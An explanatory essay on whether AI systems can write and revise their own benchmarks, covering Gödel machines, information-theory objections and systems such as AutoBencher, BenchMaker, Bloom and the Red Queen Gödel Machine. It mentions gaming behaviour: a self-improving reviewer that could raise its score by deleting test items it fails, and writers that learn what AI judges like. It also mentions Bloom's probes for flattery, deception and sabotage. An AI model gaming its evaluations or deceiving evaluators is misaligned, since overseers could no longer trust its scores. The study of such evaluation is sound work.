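The machine makes the change only when it finds such a proof. If it kept its present code, it would continue searching, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, given the utility function and assuming that the axioms are consistent.

Schmidhuber lets the machine rewrite its utility function too, but only after it proves that the change is useful according to the present function. This is his answer to the worry that it might adopt a bogus function that gave huge rewards for nothing. A Gödel machine that valued finding bugs could replace a slow way of counting them with a faster one if it could prove that the time saved would lead to more bugs found. It could switch to valuing how much junior programmers learn only if it could prove that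 this would also lead to more bugs found, so it could never conclude that finding bugs had been the wrong thing to value.

Each proof must also account for the later changes that a rewrite makes possible. The original utility function therefore governs the whole series of changes, even after the machine has replaced it. This prevents the true score from drifting downwards, as long as the utility function is the true score. If the designers had told the machine to value only bugs found within a minute, it could correctly prove that replacing p₀ with p₃ was worthwhile.

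To be certain that every change is an improvement, the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, a machine that requires proof misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving q better than p can require proving that p never stops, and no fixed proof system can prove this for every p that never stops. Schmidhuber accepts this limitation. In practice, designers have mostly abandoned proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews recent self-improving systems and finds that they rely on statistical estimates or outside benchmarks. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, depends on benchmarks and criteria that people designed.

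### Whether a program can produce more than it contains

A separate argument comes from information theory. Mind Matters, a website connected to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, has published several versions of it by the computer engineer Eric Holloway. Holloway (2023), in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, writes D for a dataset that people produced, T for the training procedure, and G for the process by which the trained model generates new data. He measures information by entropy, H, which is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. Applying a function to data can't increase its entropy, so

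H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D).

He concludes that AI never creates new information and will never replace human creativity. If he were right, a benchmark written by a model would contain only what people had already put into the training data.

The inequality is correct for deterministic functions, but entropy is a poor measure of what makes a text or a test valuable. Holloway had made this point himself in Mind Matters' *Artificial intelligence is impossible* (2018). A lecturer who spent an hour flipping a coin and calling out the results would produce plenty of entropy but nothing of value to the audience. In that article, Holloway relied instead on mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, reading a sign at a fork in the road tells a traveller which way is home.

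Mutual information also has a conservation law. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a precise version, in which a deterministic program can increase the information one object carries about another by at most a constant, and adding randomness helps only with negligible probability. Holloway argues that human minds escape this law, citing the person who designed the sign. But the designer had to find out where the roads went, perhaps from a map or by travelling them. A machine with the same map could make the same sign, and neither the designer nor the machine would have created the information from nothing.

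Another version of the argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. A closed deterministic system can't substantially raise its own complexity, because its initial program and the number of steps to run are enough to produce any later state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity and Intelligence*, accepts this but denies that it limits intelligence. Random noise has the highest complexity, so a mind could become more complex by absorbing noise without learning anything. Conversely, he imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which a vast civilisation evolves. By this measure the civilisation is far simpler than a single human brain, but it could do much more.

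In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the puzzle to the assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. The rules of chess already contain every good strategy for such an observer, but anyone with less computing power gains a lot from working the strategies out. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, reached superhuman strength from rules that fit on a page, without using any human games.

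They propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, which they call epiplexity. In one experiment they trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. Under one rule the models quickly learned to do this, so there was little structure to find. A second rule produced results that looked random to the models, and they learned almost nothing. A third produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, from which they gradually learned a great deal. The three rules were about equally short and took equal amounts of computation. Computation can therefore create structure worth learning, but it doesn't always.

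A test item can be useful without containing anything new in Holloway's sense. Skaba's factoring example also works in reverse. A program that multiplies two large primes and sets the product as a factoring problem already has the answer key, even if it could never have factored that product. A test author therefore doesn't always need to be more capable than the systems it tests.

However, no amount of calculation will tell a model which bugs programmers at a particular company tend to miss if the model has no data about that company. The usual reply to Holloway is that such data can come from the world. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept the conservation laws but point out that they only limit what a learner can extract from its present evidence. New measurements and experiments raise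 that limit. The learner may also have yet to extract much of what its present evidence allows. For example, if one of eight files contains a bug, identifying that file takes three bits of information. A reviewer who has opened four of the files has learned two bits on average, and could learn the rest without new data by opening the others.

Zenil and colleagues do see a real limit in a model that learns only from its own output. If a successor R trains on the output of a model Q, its expected loss is

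H(Q) + D_KL(Q‖R),

where the last term measures how far R differs from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The ideal successor is therefore an exact copy, and the training provides no direction for improvement. Something else has to determine which changes are better. It needn't be a person, since the rules of a game, a proof checker or the measured speed of a program can do the job.

The amount of outside correction can also be small. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation mixes its own output with a share of real data. If the share shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a tenth of the original error remains after nine rounds, and the error eventually disappears. If it shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains for ever. Whether the error disappears therefore depends on the total correction over time, not on whether people supply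 a fixed proportion of the data.

Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) adds two further objections. The programmer Jonathan Bartlett cites the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no search method is good at every problem. Schmidhuber answers that the theorems cover only problems drawn at random, with equal probability, from a finite set of possibilities. Real bugs are not equally probable, since programmers make some mistakes far more often than others.

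Holloway argues in the same article that algorithms can't generate endless novelty, and that people are the only known source of fundamental insights. He cites his own paper, but its title says only that the observation of unbounded novelty is "unknowable". A process might produce new things forever without anyone being able to prove that it would. His claim about insight was easier to defend in 2020 than it is now that AI systems have solved long-open mathematical problems.

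### Whether the limits apply to people

Moser and colleagues write that their theorems don't constrain a gate that consults a human, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure that always finishes. This follows from their definitions, but it doesn't show that people can do what machines can't.

People might fall outside the theorems because they don't always reach a verdict. But a machine could also be allowed to leave cases undecided, and that freedom wouldn't help a company that had to decide by Friday. The other possibility is that no computer could imitate human judgement, even in principle. Holloway believes something like this, but the theorems provide no evidence for it. If the brain follows laws that a computer could simulate, a person who always decided by a deadline would be subject to the same theorem as any other gate, and would judge at least one possible program wrongly.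 That program would have to contain a simulation of the person, so it isn't a practical concern. A committee that applied a fully specified written procedure would be an ordinary gate, whether or not brains are computable.

Schmidhuber takes a similar view of proof. If there is no proof that a rewrite would help, he writes, people can't do much about it either. People can still try a change they can't prove is good, but so can a machine with a less strict test for accepting changes than the one his machine uses.

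The history of science suggests that progress doesn't require a perfect judge. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) discusses the "bootstrap fallacy", sceptics' name for the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit. They pointed to decades of learning programs that started well and then stopped improving. Hall thought the scientific community was the best counterexample. Individual scientists become set in their views and die, but the community keeps replacing its ideas, and he saw no upper bound on what it could learn. He inferred that if people could build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build a community of them. His inference is speculative, but scientists have improved their methods of testing ideas without a procedure that accepts all good theories and rejects all bad ones.

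People do have a practical advantage when they have information that the gate lacks. For example, they might learn from a customer's complaint that the newest AI reviewer misses bugs that the old one used to catch. A machine that could read the company's support messages would have the same advantage.

### Certifying an improvement and writing a test

In the sense of these theorems, certifying that a change is an improvement means being right about every possible pair of programs. Writing a test is much less demanding. The company's benchmark of 400 old pull requests is a procedure that always finishes, so it can't be a perfect judge, even though people chose every item. It would still be worth having if it usually ranked the reviewers on the market correctly. Theorems about all possible programs can't tell us how often a test errs on the systems it is likely to be used on, because that depends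 on the test and the systems.

The proof about gates also contains a method for improving a test. Given any gate V that always finishes, a computer can construct the program q that V judges wrongly, run q to find the right verdict, and add that verdict to the gate as a special case. The new gate makes one fewer mistake. The same construction produces a program that each new gate judges wrongly, so the computer can repeat the correction without end. Correcting such contrived cases one at a time would be nearly worthless in practice, but it proves that a machine can keep improving its own tests forever while remaining subject to the theorem.

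These results also take the true score J as given. They concern how well a gate can track a standard, and they would hold whether J measured bugs caught, lessons learned by junior programmers or something nobody had thought of measuring. They therefore can't show that a machine is unable to choose a new construct, or that it would choose a good one. Majumdar's result is more useful for making that choice. He shows that an agent's generality depends on which tasks it faces and how often it faces each one, so calling a system "generally capable" has no definite meaning until someone specifies both.

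## The view that AI systems already write new benchmarks

Researchers have built systems that write benchmarks. A person describes what they want to test, and the system produces the questions, the answers and sometimes a program to mark responses. The motive is mostly practical, since benchmarks saturate quickly and writing new ones by hand takes a lot of time and expertise.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had language models write questions to test how other models behave. *BenchAgents* (2024) described language-model agents that worked with one another and with human developers to produce two benchmarks, which test planning and the ability to satisfy several constraints at once.

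### Searching for a revealing test

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) treats benchmark-writing as a search problem. People first define what makes a good test with a set of formulas, and a language model then looks for topics that score well on them. AutoBencher is a different system from the similarly named AutoBenchmark.

Let v be the list of accuracies that existing models achieve on a proposed test. The difficulty of the test is

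1 − max(v),

which is the error rate of the best model. When Li and colleagues were writing, the best model scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, so MMLU had a difficulty of 0.14. Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean, and it is low when all the models score about the same.

To calculate novelty, they use regression to predict each model's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on older ones. If v̂ is the list of predictions, then

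novelty = 1 − rank correlation(v̂, v).

Suppose the company from the earlier examples tries a new test on five AI code reviewers. If the older tests predict the reviewers' order exactly, the novelty is 0. If the top two swap places, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9 and the novelty is 0.1. If the best and worst swap places, the correlation is −0.6 and the novelty is 1.6. MMLU did badly by this standard because its ranking of models had a 94% correlation with the rankings on earlier benchmarks.

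Novelty in this sense depends on the models' results, not on what the test measures. An ordinary history quiz would be novel if a usually weak model came first, but a test of a previously unmeasured ability would not be novel if the models finished in their usual order.

The system looks for the test that maximises

novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability,

where β₁ and β₂ are weights. It considers only topics that the user counts as important, such as those whose Wikipedia pages get enough views.

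The search starts with a broad subject, such as history. GPT-4 proposes several topics, writes a short test on each and gives the tests to another model. GPT-4 then sees that model's accuracy on each topic, for example 90% on events in the Second World War, 93% on leading figures of the Industrial Revolution and 70% on the history of science, and proposes new topics that it expects to be harder. This loop uses only accuracy, because calculating novelty and separability would require testing every model on every proposed topic.

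A model that writes questions from memory may get the answers wrong, and it will struggle to write questions that it couldn't answer itself. AutoBencher, a system built by Li and colleagues, therefore gives the question writer sources that the test-takers don't have. For history, the writer works from Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it writes a program that calculates the answer, while the test-takers can't run code. For other languages, it writes the question in English and passes it through a translation system. The writer can then know the answer to a question that is hard to solve, just as someone who multiplies two primes knows the factors of the result. ChatGPT scored over 97% on questions from an earlier system that wrote from memory, but about 60% on AutoBencher's.

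AutoBencher produced about 4,000 questions in six areas. The best models' accuracy was 22% lower than on human-made benchmarks such as MMLU, and the correlation between model rankings was 27% lower. Gemini Pro, a Google model that did very well on existing history tests, did poorly on its questions about Fordism and the Permian extinction, scoring below some much smaller models.

However, the formulas can reward a test with wrong answers in its key. Such a test would make every model fail and scramble their ranking, so it could score well on difficulty and novelty. Its separability score would be low only if the models all failed to about the same extent. The method therefore needs the extra sources.

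### Reproducing the results of a human-made test

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier generators, including AutoBencher and the one Perez's team built, for relying on existing benchmarks and on designs for particular tasks. Their system, BenchMaker, needs only a description of the ability to test and the format of the questions.

BenchMaker starts by having a language model list ways questions could vary and ways to make them harder. The model writes several candidate questions at a time, and the system keeps the one that adds most to the variety of the set. The model checks every step as it writes each question, the reasoning and the answer, and starts again if it finds a mistake.

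The model then sits its own test. It answers each question T times, and the system estimates the question's difficulty as

γ = (number of answers that differ from the key) / T.

If seven answers out of ten differ from the key, γ is 0.7. γ measured difficulty much better than the model's own ratings did. On a language-understanding task, γ had a correlation of 0.415 with how often other models got the questions wrong, compared with 0.089 for the ratings. BenchMaker shows the model the hardest questions and asks it for harder ones.

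A high γ can also mean that the answer key is wrong. So when the model's most common answer differs from the key, the model compares the reasoning behind each and decides which to keep. This should remove some errors, but it can't remove a mistake the model makes both when writing the test and when taking it.

Yuan and colleagues assessed the results on ten criteria, including the correctness of the answers, the variety of the questions and the cost. A language model did some of the judging, so they tested it for bias on questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that they trusted to be correct and relevant. When the model wrote a longer analysis, it tended to rate correctness lower and relevance higher. They used regression to remove this effect before comparing benchmarks.

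By these measures, BenchMaker's questions were harder and more relevant than those in human-made benchmarks, though slightly more of their answers were wrong. Across 21 models, accuracy on BenchMaker's version of MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor to MMLU, had a correlation of 0.969 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro itself. When GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, wrote the questions, each one cost half a cent and took about 23 seconds.

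Yuan and colleagues treat this agreement as a success, while Li and colleagues regard MMLU's agreement with older tests as a fault. Both views are reasonable, because agreement with a trusted benchmark is good evidence that an automatic author can be trusted too, but a test that always agrees with existing ones can't reveal anything they miss. If the company's 400 old pull requests leaked into the AI reviewers' training data, a fresh set that gave the same ranking as the old one would be very useful, but it would also repeat any mistake the company had made in deciding what to measure. A high correlation across 21 models doesn't guarantee that the test will correctly order two reviewers of similar quality, which is often what a buyer wants to know.

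### From a request to a finished test

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, automate more of the planning. Their June project page, *BenchmarkAgent*, described a system that had built 15 benchmarks. The current version, renamed BenchHarness, has built 16, each with 200 items, from combinations of text, images and audio.

The user might ask for a test of whether a model can follow one speaker while other people talk over them. A planner, made up of several language-model agents, divides this request into subtasks, searches for existing datasets that could supply material and decides how many items to take from each. If it can't find suitable data for a subtask, it revises the subtask. A second component considers two or three designs for each piece of source material, chooses one and builds the item. It has tools for generating speech, overlapping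 voices, adding background noise and blurring images. A model reviews each item, can have it repaired once, and accepts or rejects it.

For a benchmark on reasoning about animals, the system found a photograph of a German Shepherd labelled with its breed. It looked up the breed's history and found that these dogs used to patrol the edges of grazing land to keep sheep inside. It then wrote a question, accompanied only by the photograph, about how a farmer could take over the dog's traditional role while still giving the dog other useful work with the flock. Answering requires recognising the breed and knowing its history.

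Two people checked 50 items from each benchmark. They found that 99.1% had proper support in the source material and 99.6% tested what the user had asked for. Reviewers also checked the answers to all the items and judged 98.2% correct. This last figure is less independent because GPT-6.1-Sol, the OpenAI model that built the benchmarks, helped the reviewers check the answers. It was also one of the two model judges, whose average scores ranged from 98.3 to 99.9 out of 100.

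The benchmarks were also harder than their sources. For six of them, Xiong and colleagues could compare the new items directly with the original tasks. Models scored 80% to 100% on the originals and 5.8 to 72.7 percentage points lower on the new items. The gaps between pairs of models grew by 2.9 to 27.3 points, so the new items also distinguished better between models.

GPT-6.1-Sol, which wrote the benchmarks, scored between 91.5% and 98.5% on the seven that combined images with text. In geographic reasoning, three models scored 98% or more. BenchHarness can turn a nearly saturated test into one that is hard for most models, but these seven benchmarks leave little room to measure models stronger than GPT-6.1-Sol.

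Much of the quality comes from careful planning. Xiong and colleagues compared the full system with a single agent given the same request and tools, using four language models and three of the benchmarks. The full system's average rating for relevance to the request was 92.1, compared with 78.2 for the single agent, and its rating for valid answers was 95.8, compared with 91.2.

The requests also contain a good deal of planning. In the one for following a speaker, the model should get a sample of the speaker's voice, and later speech must not clearly repeat the information needed for the answer. These conditions show that the person who wrote the request had already thought about how a model might cheat.

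### Letting a model write the marking program

Most of these systems score answers by the share that match the answer key. In *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) went further and had models write practical exams for office jobs, including the programs that mark them.

They started with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and took 2,058 core tasks from business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which of these an exam could test using only text and data, with no spreadsheets, web searches or other tools. Only 149 tasks (7%) qualified, so the exams cover a small and unusual part of office work.

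For each task, the exam-writing model worked through six steps:

1. It described the purpose and structure of the exam.
2. It wrote instructions for the candidate.
3. It invented the materials, such as a table of a farm's accounts.
4. It specified the format of the answers.
5. It wrote an answer key and the criteria for passing.
6. It wrote a program to mark the answers.

The same model then checked that the exam made sense and didn't refer to missing images or invented websites. The system also ran the answer key through the marking program. If the key scored less than 99%, the model rewrote both the key and the program. After three failures, the system discarded the exam.

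Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced exams that passed every check for 83% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for 16%. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had developed the procedure with Claude, which probably raised its score. Most of o3's failures were exams that didn't make sense. One, meant to test whether a programmer could fix errors, let candidates report for themselves whether their programs worked. The checks caught this one, but del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler say that similar errors may remain in exams that passed.

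The check on the answer key shows only that the key and the marking program agree, and the same model wrote both. If the key had the wrong tax total and the program awarded marks for that total, the exam would still pass the check.

Such errors could explain some of the results. Models averaged 81.0% on an exam about working out subtotals, taxes and shipping costs, but 12.9% on one about calculating revenue, sales and expenses. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler think the low scores on tasks like the second show that models are bad at precise calculation. But the first task also requires calculation, and a fault in the second exam could have produced the same result. Their figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

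The main result is that models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, while those released in 2025 averaged 66.5%. Part of this increase came from models following the instructions better. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed to submit a valid answer 48.8% of the time, often because it explained how to do the exam instead of doing it. Failing to follow instructions is a real problem in an office assistant, but it is different from lacking accounting skill.

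Favouritism towards an exam's author can't explain most of the differences in scores, because the 13 models that took the exams ranked similarly whichever model had written them. On the 13 tasks for which o3, Claude and Gemini had all written valid exams, o3 scored 43% on its own exams, compared with 26% for Claude and 21% for Gemini. Gemini, however, came last of the three on the exams it had written.

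### Revising tasks after watching models solve them

The Brookings system discards an exam if it fails the checks. AutoSciBench, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) presented in October, also rewrites tasks that are too easy. It builds tests for AI agents that analyse scientific data, and its creators used it in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging.

AutoSciBench plans each task at two levels. A "concept" specifies the scientific topic, the kind of data and the operations the agent must perform. A "recipe" specifies how to turn the concept into a particular question with data files and a correct answer. The system gets its first concepts from 100 questions in an existing benchmark and from published research in the field.

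A solver model then tries the task several times. A judge examines its work and decides whether the question has a clear, checkable answer and how often the solver found it. If the task isn't both checkable and hard, an agent revises it, either by keeping the concept and changing the recipe or by replacing the concept with one that requires a different kind of reasoning. The cycle can run for up to ten rounds. Afterwards the system records what made the task too easy and which changes helped, and uses these notes when it proposes new concepts.

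In one task, the solver had to work out how many molecules a sample had originally contained. Biologists attach a short genetic barcode to each molecule before copying it, so that they can count the originals later. In the first version, the solver only had to count the different barcodes. The system then added misread letters like those real sequencing machines produce, so two different barcodes could come from the same molecule. The solver failed all three attempts because it counted the misread barcodes as extra molecules. The revision was good because a biologist who made the same mistake with real data would also get the wrong answer.

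Kim and colleagues had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, write benchmarks, with each model also acting as the solver for its own tasks. They then tested ten models. In computational biology, the average score was 79.8% on the human-made benchmark, 57.4% on Claude's and 74.1% on GPT's. In materials science, the averages were 95.7%, 70.2% and 77.6%. Claude wrote the harder tests even though GPT-5.6 Sol was generally the better solver, so being better at solving tasks doesn't necessarily make a model better at writing them.

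In a materials science experiment, solvers succeeded 66.7% of the time when the system wrote new concepts without notes from earlier tasks, and 35.0% of the time when it used the notes.

Harder tasks are an improvement only if their answers are right. To check quality, Kim and colleagues had models rate the tasks from 1 to 5 for checkability, usefulness and suitability for testing agents. The machine-made benchmarks got higher average ratings than the human-made ones in all three fields. However, the judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also written the machine-made tasks. In materials science, even these judges rated the new answers less checkable, at 3.49 for Claude's benchmark and 3.93 for GPT's, compared with 4.76 for the human-made one. The average rose there only because the other two ratings increased by more.

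Later models' performance provides better evidence. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, gave the expected answer to 96% of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol had written in each of two fields, computational biology and materials science. Claude Opus 5, from a different company, did so for 88.7% of the biology tasks and 92.7% of the materials science tasks. If many of the answers had been wrong, these models would probably not have reached them independently. The case is weaker for the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, since Astra matched only 81.0% and 87.3% of those answers, respectively. Some of the remaining tasks may be very hard and others faulty.

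The same scores show how quickly such a test becomes outdated. Claude Opus 5 scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmarks the older model had written. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to keep generating new benchmarks with newer models, which is much easier when no person has to write the tasks.

### Measuring behaviour instead of ability

Some evaluations don't have right and wrong answers. For example, a company might want to know how often its AI reviewer flatters programmers by praising bad code. Anthropic released a tool for such cases, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bloom*.

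A researcher gives Bloom a description of a behaviour, settings and, optionally, example conversations. One agent works out in more detail what the behaviour involves and why it matters. A second invents situations that might bring it out, including the user's circumstances and the tools available to the model under test. A third acts out each situation, playing the user and making up the tools' responses as the conversation develops. A judge then rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

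Because nobody knows the true rate of flattery or deception in an ordinary model, Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models whose behaviour they had altered. For each of ten quirks, they gave a model hidden instructions to display it and checked whether Bloom could distinguish that model from the ordinary version. Bloom succeeded for every quirk except self-promotion, and when they read those conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

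The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 11 models they tried as judges, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The researchers had already improved the judge's instructions by studying its mistakes, so some of this agreement is due to human work.

The team used Bloom to build four benchmarks in a few days and ran them on 16 models. The benchmarks measured behaviours including sabotage over a long task and a model's tendency to favour itself when choosing between options. On self-preference, Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation.

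However, the results depend heavily on which model carries out the evaluation. In one case, a model was altered to become steadily more peppy during a conversation. It scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 acted out the scenarios, but the difference was only about one point when GPT-5 did, even though both runs tested the same construct with the same scenarios. Gupta and colleagues therefore tell users always to report a Bloom score together with the settings that produced it.

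### Who decided what

The table shows who made the main decisions in each system.

| System | Construct | Items | Scoring rule | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher (Li and colleagues) | Researchers chose the subjects, a model the topics | Model, mostly using outside sources | Researchers chose accuracy, a model wrote the answers | Researchers' formulas |
| BenchMaker (Yuan and colleagues) | Researchers, following existing benchmarks | Model | Researchers set the format, a model wrote the answers | The same model, using researchers' procedures |
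| BenchHarness (Xiong and colleagues) | User, with subtasks chosen by models | Models, using existing datasets | Researchers chose accuracy, models wrote the answers | Models, with human checks afterwards |
| Occupational exams (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler) | Researchers, from a government list that a model narrowed down | Model | Model, including the marking program | The same model and automatic checks; researchers later removed four exams |
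| AutoSciBench (Kim and colleagues) | Researchers chose the field, a model the concepts | Model | Researchers chose accuracy, a model wrote the answers | Model judge, using researchers' criteria |
| Bloom (Gupta and colleagues) | Researcher | Models, during the conversation | Anthropic's ten-point scale, which a model applies | Researcher, after inspecting samples |

In all six systems, models wrote the items and, where there were right answers, the answers too. AI systems therefore already add items to benchmarks, though some of the items are faulty. Writing a scoring rule for a stated construct is only partly automated, because when a model writes an answer key, someone else has usually decided that only right answers count. The occupational exams are the clearest exception, because the model also set the criteria for passing and wrote the program that applied them.

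Models often also accepted the finished items without a person looking at each one. But people had decided what made an item acceptable, using formulas in AutoBencher and requiring that tasks be checkable and hard in AutoSciBench.

A person chose the general construct in every case except AutoBenchmark's runs without human direction, where the agent chose it. Even when a person chose the construct, models made many of the narrower choices that determine what a score means. For example, the request for a benchmark on animals mentioned both breeds and species, and BenchHarness turned it into one subtask about the history of breeds and another about the ecology of species. The model, rather than the person who made the request, may therefore have decided much of what the test measures.

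None of the six systems replaced a standard for rewarding the wrong thing. AutoSciBench comes closest, since it can abandon a concept and try another, but it does so when a task is too easy or its answer is unclear. No step in its cycle could determine that the field needed a different kind of test.

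## The view that a system can revise its tests if something outside it stays fixed

The ability to replace a test matters most when a system uses that test to improve itself. Suppose the company's AI code reviewer rewrites its own code and keeps any change that raises its score on the 400 old pull requests. Once it catches nearly all the bugs in them, hardly any change can raise the score, so it stops improving even if it still misses many bugs in new code.

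The company could let the reviewer change the test too, but then a higher score alone wouldn't show whether the reviewer had improved. If the reviewer catches 240 of the 400 bugs, it scores 60%. It could raise this to 80% by learning to catch 80 more bugs, or by deleting 100 of the pull requests whose bugs it misses.

Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine to avoid both problems. Its evaluators can change only at set times, and each new one has to beat the old one on an anchor that never changes. In an article explaining the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues compare this to a good teacher, who raises the level only once the student has mastered the current one. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, from 1973, holds that species must keep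 evolving because their competitors do.

### How the evaluators change

The system starts with a single workspace containing several AI agents. In the paper-writing experiment, a writer produces scientific papers and a reviewer accepts or rejects them. A third agent, the meta-agent, edits the code and instructions of all three agents, including itself. Each edit creates a new version of the workspace, and the old version stays available, so the versions form a family tree. The search favours branches whose descendants have done well, because a version that scores poorly can still lead to good ones.

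The search runs in stages called epochs. During each epoch, one frozen reviewer judges every writer's papers, so the writers' scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the meta-agent's edits also produce new reviewers, called challengers, which the system tests on the anchor, here a set of human-written papers with known accept-or-reject decisions.

At the end of the epoch, a challenger takes over only if it has a higher score than the current reviewer on a deliberately cautious measure. If an evaluator has judged S anchor papers correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution

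Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

which is a level that its true accuracy probably exceeds. A reviewer that was right about 80 papers out of 100 scores about 0.73. A challenger that was right about 9 out of 10 scores only 0.64, because ten papers are weak evidence. If it went on to get 90 out of 100 right, its score would rise to 0.84 and it would take over.

The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. The papers and workspace versions remain, and the new reviewer judges old papers only when the search returns to them. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control experiment, replacing the reviewer hardly changed the ranking of the versions, so the new reviewer had little influence on the search.

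Judging old papers again costs money, so the reviewer can change only after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 evaluations and so on. Even if every change meant redoing all earlier evaluations, a run of 12,288 evaluations would need fewer than 24,576 repeats. If the reviewer could change after every evaluation, the number of repeats could reach about 75 million.

Other designs for self-modifying systems also separate using a rule from revising it. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent system that can rewrite the rules it uses to build its successors. The current rules stay fixed while it builds a successor, and any revised rules take effect only in that successor.

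Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system compares reviewers on the whole anchor, every replacement raises accuracy on it. As long as the anchor records what people care about, this rules out drift in which each change passes the test but makes the system worse. However, unlike the writer, the reviewer still faces a fixed test, and the same proof limits how many times it can improve. If the anchor has 100 equally weighted papers, the reviewer can improve at most 100 times.

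### Results in coding, paper writing and proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, a similar search in which the evaluators never change.

In coding, good tests already exist, and the AI reviewer adds a second assessment of each patch. On DeepSWE, the best coder that the Red Queen system found passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, against 75.0% for HGM-H, a difference of only two of the 28 tasks. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, though the Red Queen system used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) in its search.

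It isn't clear that better evaluation caused the improvement on DeepSWE. The winning coder appeared after only three changes of reviewer. Every reviewer before the last one accepted at least 81.8% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, so their verdicts gave the search very little information. The last reviewer accepted only 20.8% of the failing patches, but it also rejected most of the good ones. The coder may instead have improved because of edits intended to help the reviewer, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that both used.

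Paper writing is a better test of the idea because no program can check whether a paper is good. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers by HGM-H's writer and 40.5% of those by the best Red Queen writer. A Red Queen writer found with about as much searching as HGM-H's had 38.8% of its papers accepted. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but the gap is about the same when that reviewer is excluded, at 25.7% for HGM-H and 43.7% for Red Queen.

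In a separate experiment with a cheaper model, the reviewer never changed. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although only half of the human papers in the benchmark had been accepted, so its decisions could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

No human experts read these papers, so the higher acceptance rates may mean that the papers were better, or only that the writers had learned what AI reviewers like.

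For mathematical proofs, the anchor was a set of human grades for answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Iacob and colleagues also compared their prover with IMO25, a system people had designed for these problems. Three AI graders marked each proof out of 7.

| Prover | Mean score | Mean score without the Red Queen grader | Proofs with full marks |
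|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25 (designed by people) | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| HGM-H | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The Red Queen prover has the highest mean because it wrote more proofs that were almost complete. IMO25 wrote a larger number of perfect proofs, and its mean is slightly higher than the Red Queen prover's if the Red Queen system's own grader is excluded. With only 20 problems, each mean has a standard error of about 0.4, so these differences could easily be due to chance. A Red Queen prover from earlier in the search did no better than HGM-H's.

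An experiment with another model tested the effect of replacing the grader more directly. The full system's grader agreed with human grades 67.3% of the time, and its prover scored 3.60. When the code could still evolve but the grader guiding the search stayed the same, agreement was 65.7% and the prover scored 3.05. These results favour replacement, but the uncertainty is again larger than the difference.

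### A distinction missing from the anchor

AI reviewers tend to overrate papers written by AI. HGM-H's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Accuracy on the anchor couldn't reveal this bias because the anchor contained only human-written papers.

Iacob and colleagues therefore added a second objective. Whenever a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted, and later challengers earn credit for rejecting them. A challenger's score is now roughly

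The score is half the accuracy on accepted human papers, plus a quarter of the accuracy on rejected human papers, plus a quarter of the share of collected AI papers that are rejected.

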